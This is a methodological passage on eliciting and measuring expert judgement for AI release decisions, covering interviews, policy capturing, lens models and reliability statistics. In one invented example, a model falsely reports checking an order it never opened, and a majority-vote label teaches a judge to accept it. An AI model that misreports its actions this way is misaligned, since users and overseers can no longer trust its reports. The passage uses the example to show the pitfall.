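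Real interviews are rarely this tidy. Klein and MacGregor found it particularly hard to get the cues behind decisions that commanders made by recognition, because the commanders were less conscious of those cues. It was easier when the commanders had had time to deliberate. So a tester with a vague sense that something is off would probably tell an interviewer less than this manager did. Still, the method has revealed cues that official procedures lack. In a study of paramedics, it revealed signs of a heart attack that appear before the standard symptoms, and the researchers were using them for a training video.

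Hoffman's *Knowledge Audit*, a set of general questions, may help when there is no single decision to discuss. One question is about times when the expert disagreed with the data or the equipment, as the GPT-4o testers did. Another is about a time when the expert noticed something that others did not, with the follow-up "Were you right?" Experts can have precise cues that nobody has written down. A weather forecaster in one of Hoffman's projects looked towards the city centre and counted the floors visible below the fog. If she could not see the tenth floor by 10 a.m., she expected pilots to be unable to take off until after lunch.

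### How interviews compare with other methods

Researchers started to compare elicitation methods seriously when engineers needed specialists' knowledge for expert systems. *Eliciting knowledge from experts* (Hoffman, Shadbolt and colleagues, 1995) sorts the methods into analysis of experts' usual tasks, interviews, and contrived tasks, which reveal an expert's reasoning without necessarily involving questions about it. Card sorting, in which the expert puts cases into groups, and the repertory grid are both contrived tasks.

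Burton, Shadbolt and colleagues published three experiments between 1987 and 1990 that later reviewers drew on. In two of them, laddering produced fuller information than sorting. The other, from 1987, found no difference, but its participants had little experience of the subject. Any method may draw little from people who know little, so experiments on students are a poor guide to what will work with experts.

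Dieste and Juristo's *Systematic review and aggregation of empirical studies on elicitation techniques* (2011) began with 564 publications and used 26, which contained 30 studies. The studies tested 43 techniques and used 50 measures, including how much information a technique produced, how complete it was, and how long the session and the transcription took. Few studies measured the same thing in the same way, so the reviewers could not pool the sizes of the differences. They compared the direction of the difference in each study instead, and arrived at 17 findings. Dieste, Lopez and Ramos later added 13 studies in *Updating a Systematic Review about Selection of Software Requirements Elicitation Techniques*.

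| Methods compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Interviews with sorting and thinking aloud | Interviews more effective, with very few exceptions |
| Structured with unstructured interviews | Structured more effective |
| Laddering with interviews | Almost as effective, but harder to apply |
| Laddering with sorting | Laddering gives fuller information |
| All four methods on time | No clear differences |

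The results support interviews as the default, but they are weaker than the table suggests. The reviewers gave small and large studies equal weight and, to have enough studies to combine, treated similar techniques as one. They replaced technique names with codes while combining results to keep their own preferences from affecting the outcome, but this could not make up for poor reporting in the original studies. Only three of the nine publications in the update affected any finding. Carrizo, Dieste and López, in *Identifying Moderator Variables Through Requirements Elicitation Experiments Limitations*, describe experimental research on interviews as quite limited, although interviews are the most widely used technique.

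None of the nine findings that the update added or revised concerns whether the information was correct. Counting the facts the manager mentioned would give the date on the test report the same weight as any other, even though that date decided the launch. Thinking aloud does badly in such counts, but a developer that wants to know whether a reviewer noticed a fault unprompted should still use it.

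### From interviews to automated judges

Interviews are slow, and an AI developer may need to assess thousands of outputs before a launch. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* describes a way to turn interviews like Klein's into automated tests. All five authors work at Forum AI, a company that builds such evaluations, and the paper's list of test prompts leaves room for customers' own tasks. The paper also argues that AI companies cannot credibly grade their own models, which would give them a reason to hire companies like Forum AI.

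Across several hundred hours of interviews, the experts tended to work in a similar order. They decided what kind of answer a question called for, looked at how the model had handled the question's assumptions, checked for signs of quality specific to their field, and then judged the answer as a whole. A small group at the company turned the transcripts into written standards with rating scales. Other experts, most of whom had not helped write the standards, used them to label a set of model outputs. Engineers then adjusted a language-model judge until it reproduced the labels as closely as possible. They were not allowed to change the standards to suit the judge.

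Forum AI tried this on AI reporting of news. The judge classified the sources a model cited, flagged state-controlled outlets, and decided whether an answer was politically neutral and, if not, which way it leaned. Two experts labelled the outputs independently, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. The researchers measured agreement between the two experts with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and set 0.67 as the minimum. They compared the judge's labels with the settled ones using F1, which combines the share of its labels that were right with the share of true cases it found, and is also 1 when perfect.

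| Judgement | Agreement between experts (alpha) | Judge's match with settled labels (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| State-controlled outlet | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Neutral or not | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Political lean | 0.65 | 0.79 |

All these figures come from outputs that the researchers held out while adjusting the judge. The experts' agreement on political lean fell just short of the minimum. The two columns use different measures, so they can't show that the judge agrees with an expert as well as another expert would.

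The researchers also asked two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to build judges of source quality without the experts' standards or labels. On finding bad sources, the expert-guided judge scored 0.79 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement with the experts, while Codex's judge scored 0.30 and Claude Code's scored 0.03. The expert-guided judge's ratings of whole answers matched the experts' much less closely, with a correlation of 0.37, but the other two judges had lower correlations of 0.16 and 0.14.

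The paper concludes that encoding the experts' reasoning is the critical step. The comparison does not establish this, because the expert-guided judge had labelled examples as well as the standards from the interviews, and the labels alone might have been enough. The agents also had to guess what the panel counted as a bad source, and got only one round of revision. A fairer test would give an agent the labels without the standards, and the researchers plan to separate the contributions of the experts' input.

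The procedure also removes disagreement. If experts still differ after discussing a case, a larger group considers it, and if that group cannot agree, the majority decides. The automated judge is then trained on a single label for each case. The researchers acknowledge that this "collapses ambiguity" that may be meaningful, and they plan to record contested cases in future.

Suppose three reviewers in a release review accept a conversation because the model is polite and solves the customer's problem. A fourth objects because the model wrote that it had checked an order it never opened. A majority vote labels the conversation acceptable, and a judge model trained on that label learns to accept the false report. Forum AI's raters write down the reasons for their labels, so a developer using this procedure could keep the objection and check it against the logs before choosing a label.

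### Memory and hindsight

The main objection to interviews about past decisions is that people remember a decision differently once they know how it turned out. In *I Knew It Would Happen* (1975), Fischhoff and Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes before President Nixon's 1972 visits to Beijing and Moscow. When later asked to recall their estimates, the students tended to overstate the chances they had given to events they believed had happened.

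Klein and MacGregor found that memory for critical incidents seemed good even after a year or more, and the chief described the tanker fire 18 months after it happened. They note that such incidents are vivid and that people have since thought about and discussed them. But discussion can change what people remember, as it did for students in a school busing experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe.

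Memories of a decision to delay are especially prone to hindsight bias because nobody finds out what would have happened on the original date. If engineers discover a serious fault during the two extra weeks, the manager may remember having suspected it. If they find nothing, the manager may remember a milder worry, or say the delay was only a precaution. The best time for the interview is therefore soon after the decision, while the launch is on hold and nobody knows the result. Developers release models often enough to hold these interviews regularly.

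When that isn't possible, records help. Klein and MacGregor's data sheet has a code for anything the commander did not know when it happened, with a note of when the information became available. An interviewer can mark every entry on a launch timeline in the same way. Doing this removed the shop's complaint from the manager's reasons. Records cannot correct a memory of something nobody wrote down, such as how worried the manager felt on Thursday.

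The wording of a question can help people recall what they knew when they made a decision. *Local rationality questions* (Roe, 2024) collects questions for investigators of UK maternity care who need to understand why a decision made sense at the time. One asks what the person would have told a colleague about the situation "at that point". The manager can answer this by describing what was on the screen on Friday, whereas "Why did you delay?" invites them to defend the decision.

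Moody, Blanton and Cheney, in *A Theoretically Grounded Approach to Assist Memory Recall During Information Requirements Determination*, interviewed reference librarians using a method designed to help people remember. It was more effective and more efficient than a standard interview. This is encouraging, but people who remember more can still be biased by hindsight, and the librarians were not defending a contested decision.

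Interviewing two people separately about the same decision provides a further check. The interview guide from PagerDuty, which sells software for handling technical failures, is based partly on the critical decision method. The guide recommends one-to-one conversations because they expose differences in what people believe happened and why. If the engineer in the invented case remembers warning the manager on Tuesday that nobody had tested switching back to the old model, the interviewer has a reason to search Tuesday's messages. Agreement between the engineer and the manager would be weaker evidence if they had already discussed the decision in a review meeting, so the interviews should come before the meeting.

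People also adjust their stories when they expect blame. *Reconstructing human contribution to accidents* (Dekker, 2002) contrasts an older view, that human error causes accidents, with a newer one, that human error is a symptom of trouble elsewhere in the system. A manager questioned by an interviewer who is looking for the person at fault will probably say that they carefully weighed every warning.

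The choice of incidents can mislead even when every memory is accurate. Researchers who use the method usually ask for difficult cases. For *Understanding complex clinical reasoning in infectious diseases for improving clinical decision support*, ten specialists each described a recent complex case that had been hard to diagnose or treat. An AI developer that interviews staff only about troubled launches will learn which warning signs came before trouble, but not how often the same signs came before successful launches. It should also ask about launches that caused no problems even though nobody had rehearsed returning to the old model.

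## Working out criteria from an expert's choices

An interview about a past launch depends on the manager's memory and willingness to explain. Policy capturing doesn't depend on either. The expert reads descriptions of a series of cases and gives a verdict on each, and an analyst works out from the verdicts how much weight the expert gave each factor. "Policy" here means a person's habitual way of getting from facts to a verdict, not a company's written policies.

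### From verdicts to weights

Evans, Harries and colleagues used the method in *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies* (1995) to study how family doctors around Plymouth decided whether to prescribe cholesterol-lowering drugs. Thirty-five doctors each judged 130 imaginary patients on a computer, clicking on a line from 0 to 100 per cent to show how likely they were to prescribe. The screen showed 13 facts about each patient, such as cholesterol level, smoking habits and whether the patient wanted treatment.

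Researchers start any such study by choosing factors. Hancock, Mason and Murphy (2012), in *Using the method of judgement analysis*, asked six consultant cardiologists which facts mattered in diagnosing heart failure and settled on eight. An AI developer could take its factors from repertory grids or interviews about past launches.

The analyst then writes cases in which the factors vary independently. If every heavy smoker in the set were also old, nobody could tell which fact had discouraged the doctor. Evans and colleagues generated the facts at random and kept the correlation between any two below 0.20. This method produces some odd cases. Hancock and colleagues generated 81 patients, then discarded 41 as implausible or plainly healthy after discussing them with a cardiologist. Discarding cases makes the rest easier to take seriously, but it can bring back some of the correlation, because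 the odd combinations keep the factors independent.

Once the expert has judged all the cases, the analyst fits an equation to that one person's verdicts:

verdict = constant + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + error

The x's are the facts of the case and the w's are their weights. A computer picks the weights that minimize the squared errors. The analyst also shows some cases twice, as Hancock and colleagues did with five of their 40, to see how much the expert's judgements of the same case vary.

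The wording of the question matters as much as the choice of cases. In *Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability*, Irish family doctors assessing patients with back pain gave more weight to current pain and mobility when judging how bad the case was now, and more weight to motivation when judging the risk of later disability. A reviewer asked how dangerous a model is may similarly use different weights from one asked whether to release it.

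### Twenty-four invented releases

In this invented example, a developer wants to know how one senior reviewer weighs measured risk, ease of withdrawal and testers' unease. An analyst writes 24 short descriptions of possible releases. Each factor takes one of two values, and each of the eight combinations appears in three descriptions. The reviewer rates each description from 0 (release to everyone) to 100 (withhold). Six descriptions appear again later in the session.

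| Measured risk | Withdrawal | Testers | Average verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Easy | At ease | 3 |
| High | Easy | At ease | 5 |
| Low | Hard | At ease | 9 |
| High | Hard | At ease | 43 |
| Low | Easy | Uneasy | 57 |
| High | Easy | Uneasy | 75 |
| Low | Hard | Uneasy | 71 |
| High | Hard | Uneasy | 97 |

Because the cases are balanced, each weight is the difference between two averages. The four rows with uneasy testers average 75 and the four with testers at ease average 15, so unease has a weight of 60. The same calculation gives 20 for measured risk and 20 for difficulty of withdrawal.

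After the session, the analyst asks the reviewer to divide 100 points among the factors by importance. The reviewer gives 50 to measured risk, 30 to withdrawal and 20 to testers' unease.

The repeated cases show whether the gap could come from random variation in the reviewer's verdicts. Suppose the two verdicts on each of six cases differed by 5, 10, 0, 15, 5 and 10 points. Squaring the differences, adding them up, dividing by twice the number of pairs and taking the square root gives about 6 points of random variation in a single verdict. A weight is the difference between two averages of twelve verdicts, so variation of that size would move it by roughly 5 points either way. That is too little to turn a weight of 20 into one of 60, though six pairs give only a rough estimate of the variation.

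On these cases, the reviewer's verdicts moved three times as much with the testers' unease as with either other factor. Scores from the stated weights for the eight combinations correlate with the average verdicts at only 0.67, against 0.98 for the fitted weights. These results don't show that the reviewer was hiding something, that unease deserves less weight, or that the reviewer adds up weighted factors in their head. Harries (1995), in *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, calls such a model "paramorphic", meaning that it reproduces the shape of the judgement but leaves open how the person reached it.

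### How a good fit can mislead

Despite the correlation of 0.98, the equation misses a pattern in the table. With testers at ease, high risk alone raised the verdict by 2 points and difficult withdrawal alone raised it by 6, but the two together raised it by 40. The reviewer seems to tolerate either fault alone but not both together. Statisticians call this an interaction, and an equation that only adds up the factors will split its effect evenly between the two weights. The pattern is much weaker in the rows with uneasy testers, where the figures are 18, 14 and 40. Each row has only three cases, so the analyst should write more cases of this kind before relying on the pattern.

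Correlated factors are a bigger problem. Suppose the analyst had used the company's real releases, and high risk and uneasy testers had always occurred together. The table would have only four rows, with averages of 3, 9, 75 and 97. Risk and unease together would account for 80 points, and any split of the 80 would fit equally well, including 50 for risk and 30 for unease. The reviewer's own account would therefore look much more accurate than it was.

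The weight a reviewer gives one factor can partly reflect another that is missing from the case descriptions. The reviewer may read "testers uneasy" as a sign that the safety tests missed a fault, in which case its weight of 60 partly measures distrust of the tests. The analyst could check by writing new cases that say what bothers the testers. If the weight of unease falls when the worry is about tone but stays high when it is about false reports, the reviewer was filling in a reason that the original descriptions left out.

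Weights also depend on the range of the cases. All the patients in the Plymouth study had cholesterol levels between 6.5 and 8.0, so the weight for cholesterol describes choices among people whose cholesterol was already high. If "high risk" in the invented cases meant only slightly worse test scores, a low weight for it is reasonable. The reviewer's 50 points may be an honest answer about releases in general, where the risk can be far greater. The analyst should state the range when asking the reviewer to assign points.

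### Brunswik's lens

Weights fitted to an expert's choices describe how the expert judges but don't show whether the expert is right. The psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model covers both. A doctor cannot see a patient's future heart attack and has to judge the risk from cues such as age and blood pressure, which act as the lens. Researchers fit one equation that predicts the doctor's verdicts from the cues and another that predicts the actual outcomes from the same cues, then compare the two.

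The comparison has four main quantities, all correlations. Achievement (rₐ) is how closely the verdicts follow the truth. Matching (G) is how closely the predictions of the two equations agree, which shows whether the person weights the cues as the world does. Consistency (Rₛ) is how closely the verdicts follow the person's own equation. Predictability (Rₑ) is how well the cues could predict the truth at all. They are related as follows:

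rₐ = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

C is the correlation between the errors of the two equations. It rises when a person picks up on something real that the researchers left off their list of cues, or combines the listed cues in a way that a sum cannot represent. A tester who is right about an AI model for reasons no one has named would have a higher C.

Karelaia and Hogarth's working paper *Determinants of linear judgment* (2007) gathers lens studies from five decades. It covers 259 judgement tasks from 78 publications, with an average of 19 people per task making 88 judgements each. The journal version (2008) covers 249 tasks.

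| Quantity | Average in the working paper |
|---|---|
| Achievement | 0.55 |
| Matching | 0.81 |
| Consistency | 0.80 |
| Predictability | 0.79 |

The three values are fairly high, but their product is only 0.51 (0.81 × 0.80 × 0.79), so people can weight the cues sensibly and still be only moderately accurate. Matching was 0.71 in tasks with more than three cues and 0.88 in simpler ones. Experts were no more accurate than novices overall, but C averaged 0.17 in tasks with experts and 0.03 in tasks with novices. This fits the idea that experts use information that researchers have not listed, though it could also mean that researchers give experts messier tasks.

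The averages should be treated with some caution because Karelaia and Hogarth worked from group averages, as few studies reported individual results, and most of their tasks were laboratory exercises with few cues. According to *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, earlier reviews also did not properly correct for problems such as measurement error, which may have biased their estimates.

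On average, an equation fitted to a person's verdicts would have had an achievement of 0.64, against 0.55 for the person, which has tempted people to replace experts with their own equations. The equation does better because it applies the same weights every time. That does not show that it has captured anything special about the expert. *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) reports that even linear models with random weights did better than real judges. When several cues point the same way, many sets of weights give similar answers.

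A developer can usually study only the expert's half of the lens, because it rarely learns what would have happened had it decided otherwise. It can measure consistency, but a low figure may mean either that the reviewer is erratic or that they follow a steady rule that a weighted sum doesn't fit. The repeated cases distinguish the two, because a steady reviewer will give the same verdict both times, even when the weighted sum predicts a different one.

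### How well people know their own weights

The invented reviewer's mistake is common. Harries reviewed research going back to Slovic and Lichtenstein's 1971 survey and found that weights fitted to people's verdicts consistently predicted those verdicts better than the weights people stated. This held even on cases that analysts had not used for the fitting. Across the studies, stated weights explained between 34 and 76 per cent of the variation in verdicts. Harries calls people's insight into their own weights moderate, with large differences between individuals.

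When people describe how they make decisions, they mostly err by claiming to use more information than they do. After the 130 cases, Evans and colleagues asked the Plymouth doctors to rate each fact's influence on their decisions from 0 to 10. Family history of heart disease and diabetes both got a median rating of 7. Diabetes made 20 of 33 doctors detectably more likely to prescribe, but family history did so for only seven. Doctors were usually right when they said they had ignored a fact, but less reliable when they said they had used one. The analysis will have missed some weak influences, so the doctors were probably a little more accurate than the counts suggest.

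Harries found that doctors used about four of the 12 or 13 facts on average, and tested several explanations. In one task the doctors had to choose which facts to uncover before deciding. The facts they said they used resembled the ones they uncovered more closely than the ones that influenced their verdicts. Experts may therefore report what they look at, believing that it influences their decisions. A release reviewer who always looks at the risk scores first could easily come to think that their decisions are based on those scores.

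Experts also have no special ability to recognise their own stated weights. In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, 32 family doctors tried to pick out their own policy from a set that included their colleagues'. They recognised the weights they had stated no better than the weights researchers had inferred from their decisions.

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Morris and colleagues, whose participants reported fairly accurately how they had chosen homes and films. The researchers also asked 147 decision scientists to guess the correlation between the stated and fitted weights for homes. The average guess was 0.44, little more than half the actual figure, and only three guessed as high as 0.80. Morris and colleagues blame the older studies for assuming that everybody weighs all the factors and adds them up. Only 40 per cent of their own participants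 did so, and the rest took shortcuts such as going by a single attribute. If an analyst fits an equation that adds up all the factors, a person who correctly describes a shortcut will look mistaken.

The participants also knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they chose, which busy doctors and release reviewers seldom do. Their accuracy still ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and none of the traits that Morris and colleagues measured, including how reflective people considered themselves, predicted who would do well. So a developer can't rely on even its most thoughtful-sounding reviewer to know how much weight they give each criterion, and has to compare the reviewer's account with their actual verdicts.

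### What an hour of conversation misses

Even if people only partly know their own weights, a skilled listener might infer them from a long conversation. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026) tested this with a language model as the listener. Another model interviewed 46 adults for an hour, and they typed their answers. It asked ten open questions about their lives and character, then three to five follow-ups based on their answers. The participants then responded to 25 dilemmas with no correct answer, such as how to share something out or whether to break a rule to help someone. GPT-5 tried to predict each person's responses from different parts of the interview.

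| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 39.2% |
| Answers to the ten questions | 39.5% |
| Whole interview | 40.0% |
| Interviewer's summary | 38.8% |
| Most common answer among the other participants | 40.7% |

The interview produced no measurable gain, and the margins of error rule out a gain of more than about three percentage points. Follow-up questions tailored to each person did no better than four fixed questions that 26 of the participants also answered.

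Su and colleagues then had a different model, Claude Opus 5.5, review 453 wrong predictions. In 85 per cent of them it found nothing in the transcript that favoured the person's real choice over the alternatives, so GPT-5 had rarely overlooked evidence. The follow-ups did help GPT-5 to guess the participants' personality types, raising its success rate from 33 to 54 per cent. But people's descriptions of themselves did not settle what they would do when two of their values conflicted.

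No human checked the auditor's labels, although a second model mostly agreed with them. The comparison also uses only one set of answers from each person, so it is unclear how much of the remaining error any listener could have removed. The main limitation for release decisions is that the interviewer asked about people's lives in general. The result is therefore little evidence against going over one real launch in detail, but substantial evidence against asking reviewers about their attitude to risk and deducing how they would vote. Su and colleagues recommend short scenarios with the same structure as the decision of interest, which is close to what policy capturing provides, but they did not test whether such scenarios would predict better.

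### Judging a model by feel

Policy capturing doesn't show how people trying out a model decide what to ask it, because the analyst writes the cases. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) studied this in *From Feelings to Metrics* by surveying 51 volunteers, most of them technical, and collecting 40 public comparisons of models from blogs, forums, news sites and video reviews. Of those surveyed, 82 per cent had judged models through their own informal tests, and 86 per cent had come across a model that felt very different from what its benchmark scores suggested.

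The researchers used this material to divide a vibe check into what people put in and what they look for in the answer. In their prompts, people vary the type and difficulty of the task, the background they supply and how tightly they constrain the reply. They judge the answer on correctness, clarity, tone, mental effort and how well it fits their work. Policy capturing covers only how they judge the answer. If part of the GPT-4o testers' skill lay in knowing what to type, having them judge ready-made conversations would have missed it, and the developer would also need to study their prompts.

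Itzhak and colleagues also built an automated version. They wrote four user profiles, from a beginner to an advanced developer, and gave each a weight from 1 to 5 for every quality of an answer. A language model rewrote standard programming problems as each user might have phrased them. Other models then compared two systems' answers. An answer that worked beat one that didn't, and otherwise the result depended on the profile's weights.

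For the beginner, GPT-5.1 won 3 per cent of comparisons with the smaller GPT-OSS-20B on the original problems, 6 per cent when the researchers only reworded them, and 77 per cent when they tailored the problems to the user. For the advanced developer, its win rate fell from 91 to 58 per cent. Much of the result therefore depended on how the user asked the question. But the rewriting changed the length, context and requested style all at once, so their separate effects are unclear. Six graduate students mostly agreed with the automated judges on the original problems. Agreement on the rewritten ones was low, and the sample was too small to show why, so some of the reversal may come from the automated judges' preferences.

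The researchers chose the weights themselves, so the profiles are closer to the 100 points an expert hands out than to weights fitted to anyone's choices. A developer could improve on this by having each tester choose between pairs of answers, then replacing the invented profile with weights fitted to those choices.

### Each expert as a separate study

Having few experts is less of a problem for policy capturing than for a survey, because the analyst fits a separate equation for each expert, based on the cases that expert has judged. In the invented study, 24 cases were enough to estimate each weight to within about 5 points. With 96 cases, that would narrow to about 2.5 points, if the reviewer stayed equally consistent throughout. The eight doctors in Hancock and colleagues' study took 28 minutes on average to judge 45 short cases. At that pace a hundred cases would take about an hour,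 which is reasonable to ask of someone whose judgement can delay a launch.

Collecting more cases only partly makes up for having fewer experts. A thousand verdicts from one reviewer don't show how a colleague would weigh the same facts. But if a developer has twelve qualified people and ten take part, the uncertainty about the group comes only from the other two, whom the company could name.

Averaging the experts' weights loses much of this. In the Plymouth study, smoking made 11 doctors less likely to prescribe and three more likely, and had no detectable effect on the other 19. Some doctors thought it a waste to treat cholesterol in someone who smoked, and others withheld the drug to press the patient to give up. The average weight for smoking was slightly negative, which conceals an ethical disagreement that the doctors could have discussed.

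Similar weights don't guarantee similar verdicts either. In the heart failure study, the two junior doctors' average weights were closer to the three consultants' than the middle-grade doctors' were, yet the middle-grade doctors agreed with the consultants' diagnoses more often. Weights also varied considerably within each group, so an average of two or three people may not describe any of them. A developer should compare its experts' weights and show each expert a few of the cases on which they disagreed.

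## Reliability when there are few experts

People use "reliability" for several things that a developer has to measure separately. Two reviewers who give testers' unease different weights may hold different standards, or one of them may have answered carelessly and would agree with the other if asked again next month. If the weights came from interviews, the analyst may have misread one reviewer. Even when two reviewers agree, a colleague whom nobody asked may disagree with them.

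| Question | Measure | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Does the same expert answer alike next month? | Retest correlation | covariance of the two sets of answers ÷ product of their standard deviations |
| Do different experts agree? | Intraclass correlation | variance between cases ÷ (variance between cases + variance among experts judging the same case) |
| Do two analysts code a transcript alike? | Cohen's kappa | (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) |
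| Would other experts have said the same? | 95% confidence interval | share ± 1.96 × √(share × (1 − share) ÷ number asked) |

The two correlations and kappa equal 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa equals 0 when two analysts agree only as often as they would by chance. A confidence interval is a range of shares consistent with the answers received.

### Asking the same expert again

If a reviewer rates every release 15 points more severely in December than in November, the retest correlation is still 1, because shifting every score by the same amount does not change the correlation. The developer should therefore also compare the average ratings from the two months.

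The retest correlation also depends on the choice of cases. The reviewer who judged 24 invented releases varied by about 6 points when judging the same case twice. The verdicts on the eight kinds of release ran from 3 to 97, with a standard deviation of about 34, so the retest correlation would be about 34² ÷ (34² + 6²), or 0.97. If the analyst had shown the same reviewer only borderline releases, with a standard deviation of 8, the correlation would have been 8² ÷ (8² + 6²), or 0.64. The reviewer is equally consistent with either set of releases, so the 6-point variation is more informative for the developer than either correlation.

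Much of the retest evidence comes from repertory grids. *The Repertory Grid* (Yorke, 1983), a thesis mostly critical of the method, reviews this evidence. In a study that Kelly reported, students produced about 70 per cent of the same constructs from two different lists of people. In another, students repeated the interview after a fortnight, and the two sets of constructs correlated at about 0.80 even when the students had changed some of the people they compared.

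Ratings were less stable. Yorke put the typical retest figure at about 0.60, although the studies used different indexes and intervals. In one study with two weeks between grids, individuals' figures ranged from −0.56 to 0.93, so the typical figure is a poor guide to any one expert.

Reliability also depends on what people are rating. When people ranked 15 common objects on physical qualities, and again six weeks later, their average consistency score was 0.93. When they did the same exercise with 15 photographs of people, ranked on personal qualities, it was 0.56. Yorke suggests that the extreme cases keep their places while those in the middle move almost at random. Similarly, an expert ranking releases will probably put the obvious disaster and the obvious success in the same places each time, but may reorder the doubtful launches, on which the developer most needs a judgement.

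A low consistency score can also come from a slip. One teacher in Yorke's research almost certainly swapped the ends of one of the eleven scales on the second occasion. When Yorke removed that scale, the teacher's consistency score rose from 0.50 to 0.96, while an index that compares the two grids cell by cell rose only from 0.84 to 0.89. An analyst should check for a reversed scale before concluding that an expert has changed their mind.

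Smith (2000), in *The Reliability and Validity of Structural Measures Derived from Repertory Grids*, interviewed 20 primary school teachers three times over a year. The pattern of relations among each teacher's constructs, the distinctions they drew, had a stability of 0.77 over the twelve months. This is high, but a person can keep the same pattern while changing their view of a particular case. Yorke describes a psychotherapy group whose members' constructs kept much the same relations to one another over a year, while their views of the other patients changed markedly. A release reviewer might likewise apply the same standards in June as in January but think worse of the January launch.

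Consistent answers can also leave out something important. Yorke collected 27 grids from 14 science teachers in their first year, when they could lose their jobs if they lost control of a class. Only two grids included a construct about discipline. One teacher had taken a pupil to the deputy head for punishment immediately before the interview, but produced no construct about discipline. He later said that he had serious discipline problems. Yorke allows that the teachers may have thought discipline was outside the study's scope, but a retest would not have revealed the gap either way.

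Interviews and think-aloud sessions are harder to repeat. An expert interviewed about the same launch a month later may give a matching account only because they remember the first interview. A different interviewer could check whether the expert mentions the same cues unprompted, such as the date on the test report in the invented launch delay. For think-aloud sessions, the developer can use new cases of the same kind and compare the reviewer's habits, such as how often they drop an unanswered question. Policy capturing largely avoids the problem through its repeated cases.

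### Averaging experts, and the errors they share

Suppose five reviewers each rate the same 30 releases, and the intraclass correlation is 0.4. Then 40 per cent of the variation in single ratings comes from differences between releases, and 60 per cent from who did the rating and on what day. The average of the five is more dependable than any one of them. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates by how much, where k is the number of judges and r the reliability of one:

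reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If a single judge's ratings have a reliability of 0.4, the Spearman-Brown formula puts the reliability of five judges' average rating at 5 × 0.4 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.4), or 0.77. Reaching 0.9 would take 14 judges, more than many developers could find for a specialised question.

The formula treats everything the judges have in common as a sign of the release's true quality. If all five had lived through the same embarrassing launch and now overreacted to chatty models, they would agree more, and the formula would give a higher reliability. It estimates how closely their average would match that of five other judges of the same kind, who might have the same bias.

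Shared errors also limit how much a bigger panel can help. If the errors of n judges correlate with one another at ρ, their average carries as much information as this many independent judges:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Averaging the judgements of sixteen colleagues whose errors correlate at 0.3 is about as accurate as averaging those of 16 ÷ (1 + 15 × 0.3), or about three, independent judges. A thousand such colleagues would be equivalent to no more than 1 ÷ 0.3, or 3.3, because averaging cancels individual errors but not shared ones. Colleagues can easily share errors because they read the same test reports, use the same internal tools and hear one another's opinions.

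A seventeenth colleague would add only about 0.02 of an independent judge. An equally skilled outsider whose errors were unrelated to the colleagues' errors would add one full independent judge, provided the developer gave the outsider more weight than one vote in seventeen. The correlation of 0.3 is only an illustration. To estimate the true figure, a developer would have to know how far each person had been wrong on many past questions, and few release questions get a clear answer.

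### Two analysts reading one transcript

Percentage agreement overstates reliability when one code is rare. Suppose two analysts each work through the same 100 segments of a think-aloud transcript and mark 10 as places where the reviewer set aside a doubt. Five of these are the same, so both analysts leave 85 segments unmarked. They agree on 90 of the 100 segments, but only half of the segments each one marked, which matter most, were also marked by the other. Two analysts who each marked 10 segments at random would agree on about 82 segments (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82). Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

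Guest, Bunce and Johnson (2006), in *How Many Interviews Are Enough?*, reported a kappa of 0.82 for interview transcripts. Their analysts double-coded transcripts at intervals and discussed any code that scored 0.5 or lower, then rewrote its definition and recoded where necessary. Two people can therefore reach 0.82 with a shared codebook and regular meetings. Two analysts who coded a release interview with only a list of code names would probably agree less.

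When experts think aloud, analysts must also divide the speech into segments, and they can't agree on the code for a thought if they disagree about where it begins. Some remarks, such as the invented reviewer's "well, they've said release", can be read in more than one way.

High agreement between analysts doesn't show that they understood the expert. Yorke points out that researchers tend to read a construct's short label in its ordinary sense, while the person who supplied it may have meant something private. If a tester uses "cold" for replies that ignore what the user said earlier, two analysts could both take it to mean unfriendly and agree perfectly, with a kappa of 1. The tester can read their codes and correct the mistake.

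### When new interviews stop adding anything

Researchers often stop interviewing at "saturation", when further interviews bring up little or nothing new. Guest, Bunce and Johnson studied how soon that happens, using their team's interviews with 60 women, 30 in Ghana and 30 in Nigeria, most of them sex workers. The interviews were about how people talk about sex and how truthfully they answer researchers' questions. The analysts coded the transcripts six at a time and recorded every new code.

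The Ghanaian interviews produced 109 codes, of which 80 (73 per cent) appeared in the first six interviews and 100 (92 per cent) in the first twelve. The 30 Nigerian interviews added only five more. Of the study's 36 most frequent codes, 34 had appeared by the sixth interview. Researchers usually cite these results to support the rule that twelve interviews are enough.

The rule depends on the conditions of that study, in which every woman answered the same questions in the same order and the women had much in common. The percentages also depend on when the researchers stopped interviewing. Guest, Namey and Chen (2020) acknowledge in *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* that if a study divides the codes found so far by all the codes it finds, the percentage must reach 100 at the last interview, however much remains undiscovered.

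Guest, Namey and Chen's alternative is to count the codes in the first four interviews, then the new codes that each later pair adds. In their example, the first four interviews produce 37 codes, and interviews seven and eight together add one. That is 3 per cent of 37, below a limit of 5 per cent, so the researcher can stop. A stricter rule is to continue until a pair adds no new codes. Guest, Namey and Chen tested the rules on three finished studies, drawing the interviews in random order 10,000 times.

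| Study | Typical stopping point, 5% rule | Codes found by then | Typical stopping point, nothing-new rule | Codes found by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 African American men, on seeking health care | 6 | 78% | 11 | 87% |
| 48 mothers, on medical risk in pregnancy | 6 | 79% | 11 | 87% |
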